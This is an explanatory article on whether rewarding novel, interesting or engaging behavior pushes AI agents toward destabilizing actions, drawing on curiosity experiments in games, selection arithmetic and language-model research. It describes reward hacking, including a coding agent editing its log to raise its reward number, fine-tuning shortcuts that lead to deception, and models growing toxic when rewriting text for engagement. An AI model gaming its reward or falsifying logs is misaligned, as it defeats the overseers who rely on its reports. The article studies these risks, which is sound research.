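# Does rewarding interesting or engaging behavior make AI agents take destabilizing actions?

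## The question, and how a reward selects behavior

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions over many steps in an environment, such as a video game, a web browser, a social network or a simulated town. Developers shape an agent's behavior with a reward, which is a number or a choice that determines which behavior training strengthens. Some developers reward novel, interesting or engaging behavior because a game-playing agent that never tries anything new gets stuck and a chatbot that bores people loses users.

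Fights, disasters and broken rules tend to hold attention better than a quiet day of keeping promises. If training strengthens whatever behavior is interesting, agents might learn to start fights. This is a guess, and it could be wrong, because reckless acts also end games early, put people off and grow repetitive.

### Agents, rewards and proxies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that use tools and act on their surroundings "with little to no human oversight". The question matters more for agents than for programs that only answer questions because nobody has to approve each step an agent takes. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Others start from an existing language model, which developers fine-tune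 by training it further on a narrower set of examples.

Designers can seldom measure what they want, so they reward a proxy, a measurable stand-in. For example, a news site that wants to inform its readers counts clicks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) expresses the problem as the true value of an output minus its proxy score. Early in training this gap does little damage, because outputs with high scores are mostly good. Strong optimization then pushes the system toward outputs of a kind that was rare in the data behind the proxy, where the score diverges from the true value.

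Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the reward's designer did not intend. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum that earns reward for collecting dirt. The robot might discover that it can puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever.

The most common way to train language models with rewards is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict those picks and gives each answer a single score. Training then adjusts the language model to increase that score, minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. This penalty limits how far any reward, including a reward for being interesting, can change the model.

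A developer can reward interesting behavior as a goal in itself or as a proxy for something else. A studio that trains characters for a soap opera wants drama, so if the characters burn down the village, the reward has worked as intended. If a laboratory rewards interesting experiments as a proxy and its agent starts a fire to earn the reward, that is reward hacking. The damage may be equally bad in both cases.

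The gap between aim and reward is especially large in open-ended systems, which keep producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the reward in these systems is often a guess about which creative pressures will eventually yield something useful. Their main example is biological evolution, which favored only survival and reproduction but produced human intelligence, among many other things.

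### Novelty, interestingness and engagement

People call three quite different rewards "interesting", and evidence about one of them doesn't automatically carry over to the others.

A novelty bonus is calculated from the agent's own experience, so no person has to watch the agent. A program tracks what the agent has seen or can predict, and adds reward for states that are rare or surprising by that record. The agent gets a large bonus the first time it enters a room and almost none the hundredth time.

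Interestingness is a judgment, by a person or a model standing in for one, that something is new and worth pursuing, so it requires more than novelty. If a television keeps jumping to random, unrelated channels, the next channel is always a surprise, but the earlier ones never help a viewer predict it. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain why its definition of an open-ended system requires products that are learnable as well as novel. Whether something is novel or learnable also depends on the observer. In another example from the paper, a mouse finds a series of aircraft designs novel but can't learn from them, an aerospace engineering student finds them both novel and instructive, and an alien with vast aerospace knowledge sees nothing new.

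Engagement measures what an audience does, such as clicking, replying, upvoting or spending time. People can engage with something without thinking it is good, and a plain count of replies includes "this is appalling" and "thank you" equally.

If an agent opens the floodgates of a simulated harbor, its novelty bonus is large the first time and shrinks with each flood. A judge of interestingness might rate the first flood highly, or might decide that there is nothing to learn from flooding a harbor. An audience might gather to watch or leave in disgust. Because these rewards can differ for the same action, a finding about curious game-playing agents is weak evidence about agents that compete for upvotes.

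### What counts as destabilizing

A destabilizing action is one that makes serious conflict, loss of order or hard-to-reverse harm more likely in the environment where the agent acts. Examples include breaking a truce and deleting the only backup of a hospital's database. Escalation, a narrower term, means moving to a more severe level of conflict, such as from sanctions to shelling, so it doesn't include deleting the backup.

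Harmful text is a separate matter from destabilizing actions. *LCO* (2026), a paper on keeping language-model agents within limits, includes a test in which models repeatedly rewrote tweets to raise engagement. Without a safeguard, toxicity rose in 50% to 80% of the runs. This result concerns tone and doesn't show what the same models would do with an army or a bank account. Text can also be an action, as an order to fire is, so the distinction depends on whether researchers measured how the words read or what happened in the environment afterwards.

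Varied behavior is harmless in itself. An agent that tries forty routes to the same shop, for example, endangers nobody. Novelty bonuses are designed to produce variety, so more diverse behavior under such a bonus shows that the bonus works, but not whether the agent has become more dangerous.

A nuclear strike in a war game is destabilizing within the game, though it kills no one. Determining how much it reveals about the agent's conduct elsewhere requires separate evidence.

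### Selection by arithmetic

Selection is any process that makes some behaviors more common because they score better. Examples include training, a ranking that shows certain posts to more people, and agents copying whichever neighbor is doing well. The same short formula describes all three.

Suppose a behavior makes up a share p of everything an agent does, and let w be its success, meaning how strongly the process favors it. Then:

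next share = p × w ÷ average success

*Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) gives this as the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which matches terms from game theory to terms from reinforcement learning, summarizes the equation as "Grow what is above average".

Suppose dramatic acts start at 5% of an agent's actions, and the reward selects them twice as often as the rest. Their success is 2, the success of everything else is 1, and the average is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.05. The share of dramatic acts after one step is therefore (0.05 × 2) ÷ 1.05, or about 9.5%. The table shows the shares after further steps, both for this case and for one where the reward selects dramatic acts only 0.8 times as often as the rest.

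| Round | Share if chosen 2 times as often | Share if chosen 0.8 times as often |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 17.4% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 29.6% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 45.7% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 62.7% | 1.7% |

In this example, a reward that steadily favors drama turns it from a rare behavior into the main activity within five rounds, even if no agent wants drama. A mild penalty cuts it by two thirds.

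The idea of selection can also describe how a language model learns, even though a neural network is not a population of animals. The model assigns a probability to every possible output, and these probabilities add up to one, as the shares of a population do. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that natural selection, Bayesian updating and the gradient methods of machine learning share one mathematical form.

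Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Echo Chamber*. They trained small language models from scratch on collections of solved math problems, each collection with a recognizable style, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one run, the model began with 28% of its solutions in the style of a collection called TinyGSM and 62% in another style. Within one pass through the training questions, the TinyGSM style had become dominant. The reward did not score style, but TinyGSM solutions were more often correct, so rewarding correct answers also reinforced their style.

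The behavior that is more successful at the start does not always win. In another run, Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the rival collection in the model's original training. The starting shares came out about the same, and TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate, but the rival style won and the model ended up worse at math.

A reward can also select only behaviors that already occur. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) shows that the theoretical optimum of GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, only reweights what the starting model already does, so a behavior with zero probability stays at zero. On this account, an interest reward makes existing recklessness more common but can't introduce it in a model that never acts recklessly.

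The drift penalty also limits how far a reward can shift behavior. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives a round-by-round formula for the share of rewarded outputs under GRPO. Each round multiplies the starting odds rather than the latest ones, so gains don't compound as they do in the table. With a very strong penalty (a coefficient of 5), dramatic acts that start at 5% of outputs and are the only ones rewarded settle at about 9.4%. With a weak penalty, their share can approach 100%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise finds that a flawed proxy's influence grows exponentially as the penalty shrinks.

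### The Price equation

The general rule behind the table comes from George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London. In its simple form it covers any trait that has a number:

change in the average trait = covariance of success and trait ÷ average success

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. The first round of the table can serve as a check. If every dramatic act has a trait value of 1 and every other act has a 0, the average trait is the share of dramatic acts, 0.05. The average of success times trait is 0.10, and the product of the two averages is 1.05 × 0.05 = 0.0525. The covariance is the difference, 0.0475. Dividing it by the average success, 1.05, gives 0.045, the rise from 5% to 9.5%.

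Let the trait be how destabilizing an action is, and let a reward for interesting behavior determine success. The reward then favors destabilizing actions if the covariance between the trait and success is positive, and favors them more strongly the larger that covariance is.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that the covariance is the slope of success against the trait multiplied by the variance of the trait. So even if judges strongly favor danger, selection has little effect on an agent that almost never does anything dangerous, while a much weaker preference can quickly change an agent whose behavior already includes plenty of disorder.

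Gardner also stresses that the equation defines selection and does not predict it. Researchers have to measure the sign of the covariance for a particular agent and audience, because they can't derive it from the equation. The sign may also change over time, for example if an audience drawn by the first explosion has lost interest by the tenth.

The full equation has one more term, which Gardner calls transmission, for changes in a trait as it passes from parent to offspring. Something similar happens in fine-tuning, where rewarding one behavior can change others that nobody scored. Wang and colleagues review evidence that training on seemingly harmless shortcuts can lead to deception. The covariance is still most of the question, but an interest reward might have side effects of this kind even if the covariance is zero.

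### Why interest and risk might go together

The most obvious reason for a positive covariance between risky acts and reward is that judges like the risky acts themselves. If viewers prefer duels to handshakes and vote that way, the share of duels can keep rising toward 100% for as long as that preference lasts.

Risk and interest can also share a cause, most likely rarity. People build towns, markets and computer systems so that dangerous acts seldom happen, so an agent looking for rare events will find a disproportionate number of dangerous ones. Suppose 80% of an agent's acts are common ones, of which 1% are destabilizing, and 20% are rare ones, of which 10% are destabilizing. Overall, 2.8% of its acts are destabilizing. If a reward makes rare acts twice as likely relative to common ones, regardless of danger, that share rises to 4.0% in one round. Even if the agent eventually takes only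 rare acts, the share cannot exceed 10%, because the reward does not favor dangerous rare acts over safe ones.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, argues that "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for", but only when the agent seeks them in ways that also raise its real reward. For example, training strengthens a coding agent's pursuit of a high reward number in its log files if the agent raises that number by passing more tests, but not if it edits the log, because editing leaves the real reward unchanged. Whether training strengthens the pursuit of a correlate therefore depends on what the agent is able to do. By the same reasoning, an agent with many easy, harmless ways to be surprising may have little use for the dangerous ones.

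The remaining route doesn't require any link between danger and interest. A reward scores a few qualities, and the optimizer sacrifices others that get in the way. Asking permission, checking facts and waiting for a reply all take time that an agent could spend on being interesting. If such caution lowers an agent's success by 10% each round and 95% of its behavior starts out cautious, the cautious share falls to about 45% after thirty rounds. If caution had no effect on success, its covariance with the reward would be zero and selection would not reduce it. Wang and colleagues say that a reward compresses many human concerns into one score, so very different behaviors can receive the same mark. The drift penalty gives some protection because it helps preserve the starting model's behavior, including its restraints.

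The right fix depends on the cause. If the judges favor danger itself, the designer needs different judges or an explicit penalty for dangerous actions. If the judges reward dangerous actions because they are rare, a judge that can tell a harmless oddity from a dangerous one may be enough. If training has weakened the agent's restraint, the designer needs to include restraint in the score or keep the agent closer to the starting model.

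The covariance could also be negative. A dead character can't discover anything new, and an audience has less reason to return to a ruined town. Judges may also find violence dull, which would put the agent in the right-hand column of the table.

### What would count as strong evidence

The best experiment would change only the reward. Researchers would take one model and one environment, reward one copy for interesting behavior and another for something neutral, such as finishing its tasks, and count destabilizing actions in both. A third copy with no further training would show how often the model takes such actions anyway. Researchers would need several runs of each kind, because Zhao and colleagues found that changing the mix of training data changed which style won. They would also need to test the agents in an unfamiliar environment. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection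 model* warns that agents that behave identically in training can act very differently in deployment, depending on what motivated them.

Other designs are weaker, roughly in this order:

1. Researchers change only the reward, but score text and not actions. A difference shows that the reward changed the model. The step from words to deeds stays open.
2. Researchers count actions, but vary the instructions or the situation and leave the reward alone. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark of when language-model agents break rules to get a task done, is a careful example. Violations were rare overall, and making the forbidden shortcut more useful raised them more than raising the stakes did. Such a study reveals what a situation brings out of an agent, which may differ from what a reward would teach it.
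3. Researchers take records from a live platform and check which acts won the upvotes. This comes close to estimating the covariance itself. But authors, topics and timing differ along with the acts, and the agents may have learned nothing from the votes.
4. Researchers watch agents that have no interest reward at all. These runs supply a baseline, and an important one: if agents riot without any reward for interest, then a riot among agents trained for engagement proves little.
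5. Someone offers an anecdote or an argument, the arithmetic of dramatic acts included. That can establish that an effect is possible, and perhaps where to look for it.

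## Novelty bonuses in video games

Video games are convenient for studying novelty bonuses because an agent can die thousands of times without harming anyone. A popular test is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer collects keys and treasure from rooms full of skulls, laser gates and disappearing bridges. Even a perfect player takes hundreds of steps between scoring points. An agent that presses buttons at random finds the first key once in a few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once in a few million, so it has very little to learn from if it learns only from the score.

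A novelty bonus gives the agent feedback in the meantime. The simplest kind is based on visit counts. For example, the bonus for a state might be 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has been there. Counting fails on video, though, because almost every frame differs slightly from all earlier ones and so has a count of one.

### Random network distillation

The substitute for counting that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* uses two neural networks.

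1. The program creates a target network with random weights and never changes it. For any game screen, this network outputs a list of numbers. The numbers mean nothing, but the same screen always produces the same ones.
2. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers. It practices only on screens that the agent has visited.
3. At each step, the program runs both networks on the current screen. The bonus is the squared difference between their outputs.
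4. The agent's reward is the game's points plus this bonus.

The predictor is accurate on screens like those it was trained on and inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures how unfamiliar a screen is. In a test of this idea on images of handwritten digits, predictors trained on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit had lower error on that digit when they had trained on more examples of it.

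In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with the bonus scored 8,152 on average, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without it and 4,753 for the average human. Agents rewarded only with the bonus, not with points, still found more than half of the rooms on the first level. In Venture the bonus raised the score from 0 to 1,859, in Solaris it made almost no difference, and in Pitfall! neither version earned any points.

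### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues also observed that once an agent had collected all the points it could get reliably, it often settled into playing with hazards. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Agents in Pitfall! behaved similarly.

This looks like a novelty reward drawing an agent toward danger, but the paper describes the behavior only briefly. It does not report how often the behavior happened, how many lives the agent lost to it, or whether agents without the bonus did the same. The suggested explanation is that dangerous states are hard to reach, so the agent's past experience may contain few of them compared with safe ones.

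One chart in the paper gives this idea some support. It traces the bonus through a single episode and labels many of the spikes. Four coincide with losing a life and eight with narrowly escaping an enemy, compared with three for passing a difficult obstacle and two for picking up an object. Danger was a frequent source of novelty in that episode, but the largest spike came when the agent first handled a torch.

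The reason the agents kept doing this is less clear, since a bonus for unfamiliarity should fade as the skull becomes familiar. One possible reason is that the agent and the skull can be in many combinations of positions, and an agent that often dies there gets little practice with each. Another is that the program divides the bonus by a running estimate of how much the agent's bonuses vary, which may keep a shrinking bonus large enough to affect the agent's behavior.

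### Curious agents that avoided death

Two months earlier, a team with some of the same members had reported nearly the opposite behavior. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, without giving them any points. The only reward was the error of a network that used the current screen and the agent's action to predict what the agent would see next. Researchers call such agents curious.

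The team also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal how to play. For example, in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent that earned one point for every step it stayed alive would get a high score without any curiosity. Without the signal, the agent treated death like any other event, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

Agents rewarded for novelty learned to stay alive, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, while losing the last life brings back the plain wall. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies grew longer, probably because a missed ball ends the rally and resets the game. Eventually the rallies were so long that the emulator running the game broke down.

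Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, had seen similar behavior in Super Mario Bros. An agent that earned only a curiosity reward crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies along the way. They suggest this may be because an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, which soon stops yielding curiosity rewards.

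These explanations are plausible, but neither team reports testing them with a version of the game in which dying leads somewhere new. The design of the games also helped the agents. According to the curiosity study, game designers arrange levels to lead players onward, so skilled play and new sights tend to go together. Curious agents outscored random ones in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on the version, but did worse than random in some games.

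### What decides whether danger pays

A short inequality can reconcile the skull dancers with the agents that avoided death. Suppose a hazard offers an extra bonus b over the best safe action, and kills the agent with probability p. Let L be the reward that death costs the agent, which is everything it could still expect to collect by staying alive minus what it could expect after a restart. An agent that maximizes its reward takes the risk when:

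b > p × L

The extra bonus is large if the hazard leads to unfamiliar states, and the loss is large if harm stops the agent from reaching more of them. Suppose a jump over a skull is fatal 10% of the time. Early on, with many unseen rooms ahead, the agent might lose 50 units of reward by dying, so the jump is worthwhile only if its bonus exceeds 5. Once the agent has seen every room it can reach, it might lose only 5 units, and a bonus above 0.5 is enough. The same agent could therefore avoid deadly risks at first and seek them out later, which fits the report that the dancing began after the reliable points had run out. Nobody has measured the bonus or the loss for those agents, so this remains a conjecture.

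The size of L also depends on whether the programmers end the sum of future bonuses at "game over" or let it run on into the next game. The distillation paper gives the example of a player named Alice, who attempts a tricky maneuver to reach what may be a secret room. If her future reward drops to zero when she dies, she may become too cautious to try. If the sum runs on, dying only means the tedium of replaying the early rooms. Letting the sum run on led the paper's agents to explore more rooms. The researchers kept the cutoff for the game's points, because otherwise an agent could collect a reward near the start, get itself killed and repeat this forever.

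L includes only what the agent itself loses. In Mario, curiosity gave the agent no reason to spare enemies, because killing them let it reach new parts of the level. An agent that burns down a village loses a source of novelty, but the loss is small if there is another village nearby.

The agent also has to learn how large L is, and in these games it learned by dying repeatedly, which doesn't always work. Pathak and colleagues attribute the limit of their Mario agent's progress partly to a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. The agent kept falling in, and nothing in its experience indicated that the game continued on the other side. Trial and error teaches an agent even less about a disaster that can happen only once, which is a problem for the proposal to give advanced AI curiosity as a goal.

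### Rewarding low surprise

Rewarding novelty is clearly dangerous in some environments. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues compared novelty rewards with the reverse, a reward for reaching familiar states. They used a statistical model of the states an agent had seen during the current episode, and rewarded the agent for reaching states that were likely under that model. They tested this reward in environments that change even if the agent does nothing. In Tetris the blocks keep falling, in a version of the shooting game Doom enemies throw fireballs, and a simulated humanoid starts at the edge of a cliff, already moving forward.

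The agents that sought familiar states cleared rows in Tetris almost perfectly, with no deaths by the end of training. They dodged fireballs nearly as well as an agent trained on the task itself, and they braced against the ground to stay on the cliff. Other agents were trained for comparison on random network distillation and on the curiosity reward from the Mario experiment. In Tetris, these novelty-seeking agents built more and more distinct block patterns, and their scores got worse over time. They also got worse at dodging fireballs. Novelty seeking led the humanoid to jump off the cliff and, in a further test, to roll around on a treadmill, which made its falls more varied.

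The inequality fits these results. A falling body passes through many unusual postures, so b is large. In Tetris, the board resets when it fills and play continues, so L is small.

This comparison is much better evidence than the skull observation, because the researchers varied the reward within the same environments and measured falls, damage and deaths. But they ran each method only three to five times, and they chose environments where disorder arises on its own and the goal is stability. The falls also harmed only the agent.

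Rewarding low surprise has a weakness as a remedy, because the easiest way to avoid surprise in a quiet environment is to do nothing. Agents rewarded this way can still explore. In a haunted-house game, they searched unfamiliar hallways for a door because the room behind it was free of pursuers. Adding a curiosity reward also helped the humanoid learn to walk on the treadmill. A deeper problem is that familiar states aren't necessarily good ones. An agent whose memory was filled with a checkerboard pattern at the start of a Tetris game worked to reproduce the checkerboard. By the same logic, an agent whose memory held mostly scenes of a riot would earn reward for keeping the riot going.

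### Penalizing unsafe states

A designer who knows which states are unsafe can penalize them directly. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) did this with a technique borrowed from novelty bonuses. Their simulated robots had to navigate or run without letting their total costs, such as those for entering hazards, go over a limit. Agents in such tasks often exceed the limit during training because they underestimate the cost of dangerous states.

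To correct this, the program stores the unsafe states that the agent has visited. It compares each new state with the ten most similar ones in this memory and adds a penalty that grows with the similarity. A novelty bonus built this way would instead shrink as the similarity grew, because the state would be less new to the agent. The agents broke the limits less often than agents trained with competing methods, and they performed about as well or better at their tasks. Raising the penalty by the same amount everywhere did not work as well. In one test, a fixed penalty of 5 led to more violations than a fixed penalty of 3.

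The method needs an environment that already labels some states as unsafe, and an agent that has visited a few of them. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing records in fields such as self-driving cars, where collecting new examples of accidents is too expensive. Their agents had no novelty bonus, so the experiments don't show whether the penalty would outweigh such a bonus.

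### The noisy-TV problem

A curious agent can also get stuck on something harmless. A television showing random channels or static never becomes predictable, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors can keep earning reward by watching it. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which an agent could watch indefinitely without learning anything useful.

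Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in their curiosity study by putting a television in a maze of nine rooms and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Agents with both curiosity and a reward for reaching the goal typically learned to find it every time when there was no television. Adding the television made them learn far more slowly, though some still succeeded after long training.

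In the distillation paper, the same problem appeared in Montezuma's Revenge without any television. The game was set to repeat the agent's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not predict which room it would be in next. Agents that earned a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen ended up moving back and forth between two rooms and scored only 400 points. Random network distillation avoids this problem because its predictor only has to reproduce the target network's output for the current screen, and that output involves no chance.

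Pathak and colleagues instead limited the agent's predictions to features of the scene that help identify its own actions. With this restriction, an agent still found its goal when white noise covered 40% of its view. The remedy is weaker when the agent holds the remote control, because changing the channel is then one of its own actions. The television in the maze also slowed down agents with this restriction.

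### An alarm and a random display

Static matters more when it makes an agent ignore something important than when it merely slows the agent down. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, October 2026) gives a small example. A machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At startup, the agent permanently chooses between two modes. Inspection mode immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the machine's display off. Play mode keeps the display on, and the display responds to button presses with digits and random colors. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it learns nothing by watching.

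The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. But if it chose to play, the alarm might still ring later, however long the silence lasts.

Suppose the reward is surprise, measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin toss. In the example, the alarm has a 50% chance of never ringing, and each later ringing time is half as likely as the one before. The expected surprise in each mode is then:

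| Source of surprise | Inspection | Play |
|---|---|---|
| First observation | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Alarm, over all later steps | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Display, at each later step | 0 bits | 1 bit |

After 100 steps of the display, an agent that inspected can expect a total of about 3 bits, and an agent that played can expect about 104. The paper proves that every agent that maximizes surprise skips the inspection, as long as later rewards count for somewhat less than earlier ones.

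A bonus based on visit counts has the same effect. After inspection the agent sees almost only zeros, and each additional zero earns a smaller bonus. Over 1,000 observations, a bonus of 1/√n totals roughly 60 for an agent that inspects and roughly 110 for one that presses the display's buttons evenly. A reward for empowerment, meaning influence over what the agent will observe, also favors pressing the buttons, because they control the digits.

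Rewards for learning about the world do better here. Information gain rewards the agent for reducing its uncertainty about which world it is in, and an agent that maximizes it inspects the alarm. So does an agent with any of three related rewards (Brier, Hellinger and Absolute), which measure in different ways how much its beliefs change. This result again assumes that earlier rewards count for more. If timing makes no difference, an agent that maximizes information gain has no preference between the modes, because the expected total gain is 2 bits in both.

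These rewards also differ in a second example, where an agent can either learn the results of four coin tosses all at once or learn only three of them, one at a time. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 bits for the second. The Absolute reward adds up the changes in all the agent's probabilities at each step, which gives 1.875 for the first option and 3 for the second. It is therefore higher for learning less over more steps, as is the Hellinger reward. Information gain and the Brier reward are higher for learning all four results.

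Viteri and colleagues analyze ideal agents that maximize each reward exactly, which trained agents may not do. They study exploration rather than safety, and nothing in their example penalizes danger. The agent that watches the display does no damage itself, but it would neglect a task such as guarding a building. Rewarding information gain is also risky, because an agent would favor a destructive experiment if that were the quickest way to get an answer. None of these formulas measures whether knowledge is worth having, which is one reason some researchers use a language model to judge what is interesting.

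### Capped bonuses for language models

Novelty bonuses have since spread from games to language models, where reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat the same few lines of reasoning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, estimated visit counts for text. Each time a state occurs, the program tosses a fresh set of coins, scoring heads as +1 and tails as −1. A network learns to predict the results. Its best prediction is the average of all the tosses for that state, which is +1 or −1 after one visit and close to 0 after many. The average squared prediction is about 1/n, where n is the number of visits, so the program can use it to estimate n.

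According to the paper, a bonus on every word would encourage aimless exploration. The method keeps only the strongest bonuses, and only where several words in a row have them. It also excludes text irrelevant to the task, such as computer code in a math problem that the model has to solve without tools.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, limit the size of the bonus instead. They reward a language model for math answers that it considered improbable, measured by B, the average surprise per word or word fragment. The total reward is:

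total = r + w × min(|r| ÷ 3, B)

Here r is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and w is a weight that falls during training. When w is 1, a correct answer scores between 1 and 1.33 and a wrong one between −1 and −0.67, so a wrong answer can never outscore a correct one, however novel it is. Without the cap, a model might learn to write improbable nonsense for the bonus, which is a form of reward hacking.

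With the cap and a weight that was reduced during training, the model's average score on four math tests rose from 48.2 to 50.6. When Dai and colleagues held the weight constant, the average stayed at 48.2.

A cap like this would not work unchanged in Montezuma's Revenge, because most steps in the game earn no points and a bonus limited to a third of the points would almost always be zero. The agent would stop dancing with skulls, but it would also stop the exploration the bonus was meant to encourage.

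The cap also protects only what the task reward measures. Suppose an agent can update a hospital's database in a routine way that makes a backup first, or in an unusual way that skips the backup. If both updates succeed, the routine one earns 1 and the unusual one earns up to 1.33, so training favors skipping the backup even though the cap is working as intended.

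## Search guided by what people find interesting

A novelty bonus rewards a single agent for reaching situations it has not seen before. Novelty search applies a similar idea to a population of designs, such as robot controllers or pictures. Ordinary digital evolution scores each design on how well it meets a goal, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats. Novelty search drops the goal and copies the designs that differ most from what the search has already produced.

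The idea came from Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by repeatedly picking the ones they like. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Kenneth Stanley, who helped create the site, was breeding an alien face when its eyes moved down and began to look like wheels. He soon had a picture of a car, which he had not set out to make. Stanley and Joel Lehman later based an algorithm on this experience.

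A designer still has to decide what counts as different. The usual score is a candidate's average distance from its nearest neighbors. For example, a program might describe each robot only by where it stops in a maze. A robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 meters from its three nearest neighbors then scores 2, whether or not it crashed on the way. If the description also includes the number of dents, a robot with an unusual number of dents scores higher, so the search rewards crashes until robots with every number of dents are common.

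### A language model as the judge

Formulas like this one have trouble telling a worthwhile novelty from a trivial one. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, warn that an agent could spend forever rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. They instead ask a language model what is interesting, because it has learned from a vast amount of text in which people write about what interests and bores them. Their method has four steps:

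1. The program regularly tests the agent on each task and keeps two running averages of its success rate, one of which reacts faster than the other. A large gap between them means that the agent is improving at the task or forgetting it. The program gives such tasks more weight.
2. The program tells a language model which tasks the agent already does well, and that the aim is to learn "as many interestingly different skills as possible". The model labels the other tasks interesting or boring.
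3. The program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.
4. The agent practices tasks drawn at random according to these weights, and earns a reward when it completes one.

The agent earns nothing for being interesting. The language model's judgment affects only what it practices.

The main experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The researchers mixed 15 tasks that they considered interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe, with 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent always failed. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The table gives the median of ten runs.

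| How the program chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and interest | 14 | 82 |

If the agent were making equal progress on all 105 learnable tasks, boring ones would take up 86% of its practice without the filter and about 0.6% with it. The results were similar in BabyAI, a world of small rooms and colored objects, where the agent learned 8 tasks with the filter and 4 without it. In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks, judged them, and wrote code to check whether the agent succeeded. The agent learned 13 tasks there, compared with 2 when the program added random tasks and chose among them by learning progress.

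The boring tasks in Crafter were mostly repeats, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood instead of one. In further tests, they were combinations of other tasks or rewordings of the same task. Agents trained with the language model's filter did almost as well as agents trained with a perfect filter. In the kitchen, GPT-4's suggestions included picking up a knife and slicing a potato. The strangest example in the paper, which ends with a knife in the microwave, comes from the random condition, where tasks were chosen without judging whether they were interesting.

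These experiments provide little evidence about danger. Zhang and colleagues removed enemies and hunger from Crafter to focus on gathering and crafting, and they measured learning rather than harm. We still need to know how often the judge accepts dangerous tasks compared with safe ones. Suppose it chooses from 1,000 tasks, 50 of them dangerous, and accepts 10% of the safe tasks and 40% of the dangerous ones. The agent then practices 95 safe tasks and 20 dangerous ones, so about 17% of its practice tasks are dangerous, compared with 5% of the original pool. If the judge accepts 10% of each, the share stays at 5%.

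A successor called OMNI-EPIC also writes the code for new environments. According to Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?*, a language model accepts tasks that are novel, creative, fun, useful and neither too easy nor too hard. The system invented more than 200 tasks, including dodgeball, a search-and-rescue mission, clearing dishes in a crowded restaurant and destroying a tower of blocks. The model therefore accepts both rescue and demolition, but these examples don't show whether it favors either. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, told Science News that language models are "super normie" and that this may help them find ideas that are "novel but not too novel". If he is right, a language model may select extreme acts less often than a human audience would.

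### A formal definition of open-endedness

OMNI is a step toward open-ended systems. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such systems carry special risks and that safety research has to come before deployment. They start from a formal definition adapted from Hughes and colleagues.

A system produces a series of artifacts, such as designs, programs or behaviors. An observer who has seen the first t artifacts tries to predict a later one, artifact u. Let L(t, u) be the expected loss, which measures how bad that prediction is. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

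- **Novelty:** for every t and every u after t, there is a still later artifact v such that L(t, v) > L(t, u).
- **Learnability:** for every t, u and v in that order, L(u, v) < L(t, v).

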